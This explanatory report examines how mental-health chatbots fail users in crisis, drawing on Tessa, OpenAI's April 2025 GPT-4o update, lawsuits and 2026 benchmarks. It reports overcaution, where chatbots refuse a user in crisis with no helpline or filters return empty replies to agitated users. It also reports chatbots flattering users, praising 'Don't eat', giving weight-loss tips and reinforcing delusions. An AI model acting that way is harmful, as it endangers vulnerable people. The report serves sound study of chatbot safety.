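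Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026), in *Between Help and Harm*, used messages from 12 public datasets, including counselling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations. Four experts and three models sorted 206 of them into six kinds of crisis or "no crisis". The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

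A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The average kappa between a model and an expert was 0.645 for GPT-4o mini, 0.631 for GPT-5 nano and 0.581 for Llama 4 Scout. Between two experts it was 0.553. The models matched the experts about as well as the experts matched one another, but the experts' own agreement was modest.

Much of the disagreement was over whether there was a crisis. When one expert labelled a message as an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time, and the rate was similar between GPT-4o mini and an expert. For risk-taking behaviour, the rate was 36% between experts and 52% between GPT-4o mini and an expert. A detector has to make the same distinction, and no amount of training data will make it clear if experts disagree about it.

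Both studies also used text in which crises are far more common than in ordinary chatbot use. About 69% of the posts in CRADLE Bench describe a crisis, as do about 40% of the messages in the main test set of *Between Help and Harm*. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues write that their mix mirrors real-world prevalence, but messages about suicidal thoughts make up 18.6% of their test set, more than 300 times the share OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT. The table shows how the share of crises affects the precision of the imaginary detector with 99% recall and a 1% false alarm rate.

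| Text | Share of real cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CRADLE Bench | 69% | 99.5% |
| *Between Help and Harm* | 40% | 98.5% |
| ChatGPT messages, suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 4.7% |
| ChatGPT messages, psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 1.0% |

A detector that looks nearly perfect on either benchmark could therefore raise mostly false alarms in a released chatbot.

Recognising a crisis also doesn't guarantee a good reply. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had five models answer each of 2,044 messages three times, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers. It gave the lowest score, "harmful", to 0.26% of replies from GPT-5 nano, 0.47% from GPT-4o mini, 0.51% from DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.80% from Llama 4 Scout and 2.79% from Grok 4 Fast. Most of the messages involved no crisis, which kept these rates low. For messages about self-harm, the rate was 2.88% for GPT-4o mini, 4.80% for Llama 4 Scout and 17.51%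 for Grok 4 Fast.

The rarest categories contain too few messages to give a reliable rate of harmful replies. Only 19 messages concerned risk-taking. Grok 4 Fast gave three replies to each, and eight of the 57 were harmful, a rate of 14.04%, but as few as three messages could have produced all eight. Across the categories, models did worst when people asked for information instead of saying that they were in danger. They often gave neutral, factual answers, even though models could label the same messages as signs of a crisis.

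## Why did developers miss failures before release?

A test can miss a rare failure because its sample is too small, but sample size doesn't explain why in other cases nobody wrote a test, or why a company released a version that its own testers disliked.

Developers can miss a failure in three ways. Sometimes nobody foresees the risk, as when Therabot's users asked it about sexually transmitted infections. Sometimes developers foresee the risk but never measure it, so they release the chatbot without knowing how serious the risk is. And sometimes people notice the problem before release, but their colleagues overrule them.

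These gaps need different remedies, though a single failure can involve more than one gap. Outsiders and real conversations can reveal risks that a team hasn't imagined, and new tests can measure risks it has already thought of. But if managers overrule the testers, more data won't help unless someone also has the power to stop the release.

### Messages that Tessa's designers didn't expect

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Researchers at several US universities based it on Student Bodies, an online course that had worked better with human moderators. Moderators cost too much to provide for large numbers of people, so Tessa took over part of their role. It led women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder through an introduction and eight conversations. The researchers wrote its replies in advance. To choose a reply, Tessa used software from their supplier,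 X2AI, that classified the user's message as positive, negative or unsure.

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports that 2,409 users sent the chatbot Tessa 52,129 comments between September 2019 and May 2020. From December 2019, seven team members divided up the transcripts and read them monthly. The most common problem was that Tessa could not understand or properly answer unanticipated messages.

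Many of Tessa's worst replies were compliments. The designers wanted Tessa to be encouraging, so it praised people for completing an exercise whatever they had written. The compliments suited the answers their writers expected, but some users gave very different ones. Asked when they had felt best about their body, one user said it was when they were underweight, and Tessa called it "awesome" that they could recall feeling confident. Another user, asked for a small healthy eating goal, wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa told them to pat themselves on the back.

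Tessa also raised false alarms. One user, planning how to avoid negative talk about bodies, wrote "only hurting myself with these conversations". This triggered X2AI's crisis module, which asked about suicide. The user said no, but the conversation kept looping until they wrote "I broke the bot" and left for good.

The researchers replaced most of the praise with neutral wording, wrote separate replies for negative answers and disabled trigger words unrelated to the course. Some fixes were only partial. The new reply to the goal "Don't eat" no longer praised it, but thanked the user for thinking about the question without responding to the goal itself. From 10 March 2020 the team read another 26,305 comments and found only a few minor errors. Reading the transcripts took at most 60 hours over six months, which is little time for a method that exposed so many problems. But the researchers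 did not check whether different reviewers would have flagged the same replies, or whether the changes helped users.

The designers did not foresee these failures, even though they specialized in eating disorders. Chan and colleagues advise developers to keep reading transcripts after a chatbot is finished, because any later change can cause new problems. They had seen this in January 2020, when a new reminder stopped some users from opting out of Tessa's messages. Nicholas Jacobson co-wrote the study, and his Therabot team later read every message in its own trial.

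### The upgrade that nobody told the charity about

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, put Tessa on its website in February 2022 after a clinical trial with favourable results. X2AI, also known as Cass, ran it for free. Later that year Cass added generative AI to its chatbots, including Tessa, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). Tessa could now compose answers that no specialist had written.

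In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline and start shifting to the chatbot Tessa. KFF Health News reported that one volunteer asked Tessa some common questions and got unrelated links. News of the closure broke on 24 May, and many people went to the website to test Tessa.

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. The chatbot mentioned healthy eating habits and, when she asked for more, gave her weight-loss tips. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023) reports that NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots.

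In a statement to Cheddar, NEDA first said that someone had hacked Tessa. It said the arrangement with Cass had left "zero opportunity for generative programming". NEDA later blamed Cass's upgrade instead. The parties still disagreed about much of what had happened.

| When | Event | Cass's account | NEDA's or the researchers' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Cass enables Tessa to generate answers | The contract with NEDA covered the change | NEDA did not know and would not have approved |
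| October 2022 | A specialist complains that Tessa told her to swap "unhealthy" snacks for "healthy" ones | The words came from the prewritten script | The researchers did not write them |
| Early 2023 | An answer breaks NEDA's guidelines | The generative feature wrote it, NEDA reported it and Cass dealt with it at once | NEDA's chief executive does not know which incident Cass means |
| May 2023 | Tessa gives weight-loss advice | Visitors had pressed Tessa with questions about weight, and its answers carried disclaimers | Cass's change caused it |

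If Cass is right about early 2023, NEDA had already seen one of Tessa's generated answers, though it may have thought the answer was scripted. Either way, both organisations had warning that Tessa could say things NEDA's guidelines ruled out. They seem to have seen each complaint as a reason to remove a bad sentence rather than to re-examine the whole system.

The weight-loss advice was a risk that people had imagined but not measured. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead Tessa's design, told Michigan Public that her team had prewritten the replies because AI was not ready for people with eating disorders. But the clinical trial had tested this scripted version, and NEDA thought it was still running that version, so it had no reason to repeat the tests.

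Cass told The Wall Street Journal that it restricted the system to authoritative sources, and that Tessa's diet advice came with a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider. Neither safeguard dealt with the fact that ordinary weight-loss advice can come from a reputable source and be accurate for most people, yet still worsen an eating disorder.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI's GPT-4o update is a clearer case of people noticing a problem before release. The company usually tests many small changes to a model separately, then combines them. In April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes included better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward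 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores each reply as

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂,

where r₁ is the main signal, r₂ is users' approval, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. A frank reply gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the frank reply wins by 0.76 to 0.63. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64. The main signal still favours the frank reply, but it no longer decides the result.

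The updated model flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone who was manic or suicidal.

None of the checks OpenAI ran before releasing the update specifically measured sycophancy. The offline evaluations generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process.

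Staff had also spent time talking to the model, and some of these expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The update had good results, and OpenAI chose to launch it despite their unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's written instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

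OpenAI's account also admits that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, but that "this wasn't a primary focus" of its testing at the time. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published a few days earlier, put the number of weekly users at 500 million.

OpenAI had anticipated the general risk of sycophancy, and its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it, but the company did not measure it before release. OpenAI also launched this version even though testers had noticed something wrong.

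Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a more specific warning. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had said that the update, known internally as HH, felt off and was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss ChatGPT's sycophancy. If these accounts are right, OpenAI's managers had a fairly precise description of the problem before they released the update.

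OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block future launches, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the measurements look good. These changes address both the missing test and the overruling of testers, provided that managers follow them when a launch is urgent.

### How whole teams overlook the same thing

A team can only write tests for situations that its members think of, and adding people helps less if they all think alike. Suppose each of ten testers has a 20% chance of thinking of a particular situation. If their ideas are independent, the chance that at least one thinks of it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If their training and experience are so similar that they all think of the same situations, the chance stays at 20%. OpenAI's hands-on testers were experienced model designers, so adding one psychiatric nurse might have helped more than adding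 ten more designers.

The number of possible situations also grows quickly as a conversation gets longer. Even if every user message were either positive, negative or unsure, a conversation with ten of them could take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths. For this reason, Chan and colleagues concluded that scripted chatbots work best for simple information and short exchanges.

People who have lived with an illness can recognise dangers that others miss. Maxwell said that Tessa's tips might "sound benign to the general listener", and an ordinary tester might well have approved them as sensible health advice. Jamie Drago, who works for an eating disorder treatment company, told the Daily Dot she was shocked that nobody at NEDA had considered that people struggling with food would ask about dieting. *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* describes a more recent chatbot that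 psychologists and people with lived experience of eating disorders helped to design. After these participants discussed its limits, the developers had it warn users at the start that it was not a person or a crisis service. But experience doesn't remove the need to read real conversations, since Tessa's designers had plenty of experience and still wrote praise that backfired.

Chatbots also end up doing jobs that nobody designed them for. Tessa's trial screened out women who already had an eating disorder, but a helpline for eating disorders attracts them. Fitzsimmons-Craft told Fortune (2023) that Tessa was not an open-ended tool that could offer "a listening ear" as the helpline had. NEDA denies that it meant Tessa to replace the helpline, but news coverage led many people to think so, and they asked Tessa questions it was not built to answer. Similarly, and on a far larger scale, people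 came to rely on ChatGPT, a general assistant, for personal advice.

Finally, a supplier can change a chatbot after its owner has tested it. Therapy chatbots built on another company's language model face the same risk as Tessa if that company updates the model. A charity or clinic could then keep citing a trial of a version that no longer exists. At least one eating disorder chatbot, JEM, still follows fixed rules. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high satisfaction with it in everyday use, though user satisfaction is weak evidence that it never harms anyone.

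### Problems that careful prompting didn't fix

If developers miss problems because they know too little about therapy, counsellors might write better instructions for chatbots. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) followed such an attempt from May 2023 to October 2024. The research team, based mainly at Brown University, observed seven peer counsellors trained in CBT as they wrote prompts for versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The counsellors tested each chatbot by acting as its client, in 110 sessions altogether. They met weekly to discuss what had gone wrong, and refined the prompts.

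The researchers then took 27 public transcripts of sessions between clients and human peer counsellors and had a prompted model reply to the clients' messages. Three licensed psychologists independently reviewed the results. From both parts of the study, the researchers identified 15 kinds of ethical violation that persisted across models and prompts.

Some failures came from following CBT too rigidly. In several sessions the chatbot labelled completely different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking", a standard CBT term for seeing things in extremes. Telling a model to follow an established therapy may even have encouraged this. In other sessions it lectured clients, left them little room to reach their own conclusions or gave advice that ignored their culture. For example, it told a client from the Global South, who was upset about breaking her family's rules and hurting her mother, that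 her self-worth didn't depend on other people.

The chatbot also agreed too readily. One client believed that her father wished she had never been born. The chatbot called her feeling of being a burden a very significant pain, without questioning whether the belief was true. All three psychologists thought this made things worse. Naming a client's feeling is a normal counselling technique, so a grader with a simple checklist might have given the reply a good mark for empathy.

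When a client in crisis who had spoken of rejection said they felt lonely and depressed, the chatbot replied that it couldn't help and that they should talk to someone who could. It gave no crisis number. One psychologist called this a further rejection and said it could cause more harm in a real session.

The counsellors could often correct a poor session because they knew what good therapy looked like. One said the model still made quite a few mistakes, but that they were "knowledgeable enough to redirect it". Most people who turn to a chatbot when distressed lack that knowledge, so a test in which experts play the client can make a chatbot look safer than it is.

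The study shows what kinds of problems remained after prompting but not how common they were. In the second part, the clients' messages came from the original transcripts, so the clients could not object to a bad reply or correct the model. Some violations depend on a strict view of ethics. The researchers count any "I understand" from a chatbot as deceptive empathy, on the grounds that it has no self that could understand, but not every therapist or user would call that harmful. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better with the same instructions.

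The result still matters because prompting is the cheapest way to turn a general-purpose model into a therapy chatbot. An instruction can only address a problem its author has noticed, and the model may still not follow it reliably.

### Did the companies already know enough?

The explanations so far mostly concern what developers didn't know. Critics argue instead that the companies knew enough and put engagement or speed first.

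Evidence for this view goes back to 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The companion app Replika then used OpenAI's technology, and some users said they depended on their companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was foreseen".

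By April 2025, OpenAI treated how often people came back to ChatGPT as an important measure of success. Four employees said that in the A/B test users were more likely to return daily to HH than to other versions. This result favoured the update, but the company had no test for its main fault, sycophancy. Such a test was feasible, because its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. DistressBench also raises doubt about whether developers lacked the means, because it shows that some models already do what others omit.

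The rollback also fits the critics' case, because it left ChatGPT's default model with a known problem. OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose GG because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

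But other evidence suggests that developers really didn't know about some failures. When OpenAI first studied ChatGPT's effects on emotional wellbeing, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2024, it expected the chatbot's new humanlike voice to matter. The voice made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average, though lonely or distressed people may simply use it more. In spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress, so the company could not count those crises.

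OpenAI did not always choose engagement. It stopped working with Replika, and in 2021 it barred developers from using its models for adult content. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users complained that they had lost a friend. But in October, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful to them.

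Ignorance and incentives can also reinforce each other. A company under commercial pressure is likely to measure how many users return before it measures how many become dependent, so its managers can honestly say they have no data on dependence. A company's response after it learns of a risk can help distinguish ignorance from incentives. OpenAI withdrew HH within days, which is consistent with not having known about the problem before release. It kept GG, which suggests that it gave a known risk less weight than the model's other abilities.

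A Psychiatric Times commentary (2025) called the psychological harm "foreseeable and preventable" and said that OpenAI had overruled its safety team. The New York Times investigation supports the claim that staff raised concerns and were overruled, but it doesn't show that anyone deciding on the launch expected people to end up in hospital. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases don't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, and HH was in use too briefly to account for troubles that lasted weeks or months.

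Engagement explains Tessa's failure less well. NEDA paid nothing for the service and took it down within a day of seeing Maxwell's screenshots. Poor communication and the assumption that an upgrade couldn't fundamentally change Tessa are enough to explain the failure.

### What plaintiffs allege and how OpenAI replies

Courts are now considering the rival explanations. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide that April after months of using ChatGPT, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, though this does not establish that ChatGPT caused his death.

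Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to an Associated Press report as summarised by the Japanese incident tracker Remember Who Did What. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a later case in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that a lack of safeguards allowed ChatGPT to drive him deeper into his delusions.

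*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that a San Francisco judge was handling 33 coordinated suits by 1 December 2026. It describes a father who lost his 15-year-old son in April 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT raised dark philosophical ideas unprompted to deepen his son's engagement, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when the boy spoke of suicide. The conversations took place well after OpenAI withdrew HH and announced improvements to GPT-5, so if the allegations are true, those changes did not prevent a similar failure.

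Governments have made broader claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, British Columbia in September and eight more US states on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also allege that it rushed from one model to the next with too little safety testing, and that the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion show that it tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. In its account of April 2025, OpenAI confirms that it released a sycophantic model without a test for sycophancy. It attributes this to mistakes in training and review, and does not accept that it set out to create dependence.

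OpenAI answered the states by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it said that "no system can be perfect" but that it would keep working with experts on further safeguards. On the private suits, OpenAI asks people in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) to reserve judgement, because initial filings often leave out many of the circumstances. This caution is fair, since a complaint presents messages that one side chose from what may be thousands, but it also applies to OpenAI's account of its own decisions.

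In a Florida case about a mass shooting, OpenAI also told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman, a ChatGPT user, planned and that it had no duty to warn anyone, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. This defence may be weaker where plaintiffs blame a general flaw in the model, because it is much easier to recognise that a model tends to agree with everyone than to predict what one person will do.

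A central question in the San Francisco cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The families call it a product with a defective design. OpenAI calls it a service, which would put it outside the stricter rules of product liability. Under those rules, the families could win by proving that a defect caused the harm, even if OpenAI had not been careless. In a negligence claim, much more depends on what the company knew or should have known. OpenAI's defence would then be stronger if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the risk, and weaker if its own testers had warned about it. New laws may impose duties on chatbot companies whatever the courts decide.

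## Which situations do current chatbots still handle badly?

Current chatbots rarely encourage suicide outright, but they often miss danger that a user only hints at. They also do worse when a conversation becomes dangerous gradually, and when a person in danger asks for a story or a diet instead of help. Several large evaluations from 2026 show these weaknesses, though none tested chatbots on real people in crisis.

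### What has improved

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, released the largest of these evaluations on 31 August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Language models played 157 users, many of them designed as difficult edge cases. These simulated users talked to 77 variants of models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers released between May 2024 and July 2026.

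Automated judges checked each conversation for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while clinicians know less about whether the rest help or harm.

Transluce found that the newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they connected people to human support much more often than older models did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce chose so many hard cases that these rates don't describe ordinary use. But the models faced the same simulated users, so easier cases can't explain the drop.

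Most researchers test models through an API, a connection for software developers that bypasses the consumer app. If the apps added strong safeguards, these tests would make chatbots look more dangerous than they are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the apps with the API. Apart from banners showing sources of help, the apps were not generally safer.

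API tests are therefore a reasonable guide to what a chatbot writes to ordinary users, though they leave out banners, which may supply a helpline number that the reply omits. The comparison could not include older models such as GPT-4o, which developers had already removed from their apps, so those models may have behaved differently in the apps than in Transluce's tests.

### Recognising a crisis but not doing enough

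A reply can be harmless but not very helpful. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference by testing 25 models on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. They also listed what a good reply to each conversation should do, starting from a language model's draft, and gave each item a weight from 1 to 20.

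A reply's score is the share of the total weight that it earns:

S = Σwᵢℓᵢ / Σwᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of item i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a list gives 18 points for naming a crisis line, 12 for acknowledging the person's pain and 6 for explaining that the chatbot is not a clinician. A reply that does only the first two earns 30 of 36 points, or 83%.

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. The clinicians' own reference answers scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the scoring list when they wrote them. Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest, at 41.2%, largely because it often failed to detect a crisis. Muse Spark 1.2 did everything on the list in 40.4% of conversations, and the median model did so in 2.3%.

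The table shows the seven dimensions that the lists covered. The last column gives the highest score that any model reached.

| What the reply should do | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that the chatbot is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |
| Offer steps to reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Give the right sources of help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Recognise the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
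| Show compassion without sycophancy | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Avoid shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |

Models did best at avoiding bad behaviour and worst at taking useful action. A test that counted only harmful replies would miss most of the difference between the models.

The best-known result is that models often recognise a crisis but don't fully direct the user to help. Of the 36,337 scored conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising a crisis, 12,824 (35.3%) lacked at least one required action concerning sources of help, such as naming a service that the clinician had specified. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources".

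Most of these conversations did offer some kind of help, so that description is too strong. Rein and colleagues examined a random 200 of them and found that 94.5% included some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. A chatbot could give a helpline number and still count as missing an action if the clinician also wanted it to suggest a safety step.

The chatbot never offered a route to help in only 5.5% of the sampled conversations. If the sample is representative, that is about 2% of the conversations in which a model had recognised the crisis (0.353 × 0.055 ≈ 0.019). The final reply offered no route in 18% of the sample, mostly because the chatbot had mentioned one earlier and not repeated it. Failing to repeat a route is less serious than never giving one, because a person who saw a phone number two messages ago may still have it.

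### What one model's success shows

Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest on the two dimensions where the median model did worst, reducing distress and explaining the chatbot's limits. Since a released model can already do both much more reliably than most, other developers can't blame current technology for their models' results.

Muse Spark 1.2 ranked first, but other chatbots shouldn't necessarily copy it. Its replies had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 across the models. Longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion, and when the researchers adjusted for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell to seventh. That adjustment may be too harsh, because a safety plan needs some length, but someone in a crisis may not read a reply that long. The low scores for explaining that a chatbot is not a clinician are weak evidence of danger, because the language model that drafted the lists of criteria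 put this item in every one, whether or not the situation called for it.

The researchers may also have a conflict of interest, because they work at Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025, and Meta's models took the first three places. The top five stayed the same when judges from Google, Mistral and OpenAI regraded the replies, so a biased Meta judge does not explain the result.

Many models may omit these actions because they judge replies by a different standard from the clinicians'. The researchers showed 22 models replies of their own that had failed a criterion, each paired with a reply that met it. For 85% of the lost points, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion when told what to look for, but without that guidance did not choose it as the better message to send. This suggests that training could fix many of the omissions, if developers agree with the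 clinicians about what a good reply includes.

Safety filters can also react to the wrong signals. Rein and colleagues got an empty reply from Claude Fable 5 in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user became increasingly agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide. The researchers couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model, and users of the app may never have encountered it.

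The filter also distorted the comparison with the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, which scored higher (71.6% against 69.4%) because it answered more often. In conversations where both versions replied, the newer one scored slightly lower (72.6% against 74.9%).

### Indirect signals

People in danger often don't say so directly. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen et al., 2026) tested how chatbots respond to hints of danger from teenagers aged 13 to 17. Researchers from the evaluation company Vals AI and Stanford University had clinicians write 106 scenarios, then expanded them into 983 versions. In some, the teenager spoke openly, while in others they revealed less, refused help or argued with the chatbot. A language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbot configurations, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon.

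When a teenager showed warning signs without mentioning suicide, the chatbots failed to respond properly in 52% of cases. Giving the chatbots instructions for talking to teenagers did not change this figure.

Such figures overstate the risk in a single conversation because the researchers counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario. A chatbot with an independent 6% chance of failing each of nine versions would fail at least one of them 43% of the time (1 − 0.94⁹). In one comparison of individual conversations across all criteria, failure rates were still high at about 20–24%, roughly half the study's overall rate of 43.3%.

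Nine of the chatbots saved the reasoning they produced before replying, and it shows that some failures began when a chatbot noted an important detail but didn't connect it to a risk. This happened in 30% of cases after the teenager's opening message. The reasoning treated the detail as a safety concern in 69% of cases and left it out in only 1%.

Replies failed far less often when the reasoning identified the risk and planned every step the situation required. Of these replies, 14% failed, compared with 58% when the reasoning identified the risk but left out a required step, and 66% when it missed the risk. Some steps were left out deliberately, nearly always because the teenager had already refused help. These percentages are approximate because another language model classified the reasoning, and risks may be easier to identify in cases that are also easier to handle.

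Common Sense Media (2025), a US organisation that reviews technology for families, had described the same weakness as "missed breadcrumbs". In its tests, chatbots got sidetracked by minor details or gave general advice when they should have sent a teenager to professional help. It attributed this partly to chatbots processing each message independently. That is probably not the main reason, since a language model normally receives the earlier conversation along with each new message. The reasoning in SAFE-Teen suggests that models have the clues but don't always combine them.

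Apps built for mental health can make similar mistakes. Alongside, an app for students, labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", according to Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*. A school counsellor who relied on its dashboard could have missed a student in crisis.

A benchmark from mpathic, a Seattle company, also found that models handled obvious risk better than hints of it. Fifty clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, which the company used to test six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, while GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies. Danielle Schlosser, a co-founder, said in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* that almost all the models struggled with less obvious signals. GeekWire reports that the models generally avoided harm but fell short of what a clinician would consider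 adequate in a real crisis.

AI companies pay mpathic for advice on these conversations, so it gains if they believe there is still a problem to solve, though it also has a reason not to offend them. Its finding is more credible because SAFE-Teen found a similar weakness.

### Slow escalation

A chatbot may respond well at first and then be drawn into something harmful. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) followed this process turn by turn in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, published in Nature Medicine. They combined each of five conditions with each of six things a user might want, such as agreement with a false belief, reassurance or help with a risky plan. They ran three conversations per combination with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810.

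Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to look for ways to make the chatbot fail but not to ask for step-by-step help with self-harm or violence. Each conversation ended when the chatbot failed or after ten exchanges. A language model rated each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

The chatbots' replies became more concerning as conversations went on. They worsened fastest when the simulated user had mania or psychosis, and also quickly when the user sought to depend on the chatbot or glorified their distress. Some conversations stayed safe, and a few went wrong and then recovered. The simulated user kept trying to provoke a failure, which may explain part of the overall worsening.

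An experiment showed that a chatbot's earlier replies also affect the safety of its later ones. The researchers took the first reply in a conversation to score at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where higher is less safe, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in an unchanged copy of the conversation. The effect is small, but it came from changing a single message, so developers might prevent some later failures by catching the first bad reply.

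*DistressBench* offers weaker evidence. Models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations with several exchanges, but the longer conversations may simply have been harder. In a separate exercise, people trained to provoke failures held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges with one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The model committed at least one violation in 18 of them, most often by agreeing too readily with someone in crisis. This shows that the model can fail under persistent pressure, but not how common such failures are in ordinary use.

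Chatbots' replies can get worse as a conversation grows longer, but developers can reduce this problem. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of long conversations, published by OpenAI in October 2025. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies as the number of earlier messages grew, while the October version stayed more stable.

But even 40 exchanges cover only a small part of what worries clinicians. Morrin and colleagues describe people who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, sometimes through hundreds of exchanges. Transluce's simulated conversations averaged about 20 messages and SAFE-Teen's had at most 20 exchanges, so neither can show what happens when someone talks to the same chatbot every night for months.

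Some slow harms may not appear in any message. A person might sleep less, see friends less often and think about little except the chatbot, while each of its replies looks acceptable. Most evaluations have concentrated on emergencies, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The company developed that benchmark with more than 80 mental health experts to cover a wider range of conversations, but testing more conversations still can't measure changes in a person's life afterwards, such as how they sleep.

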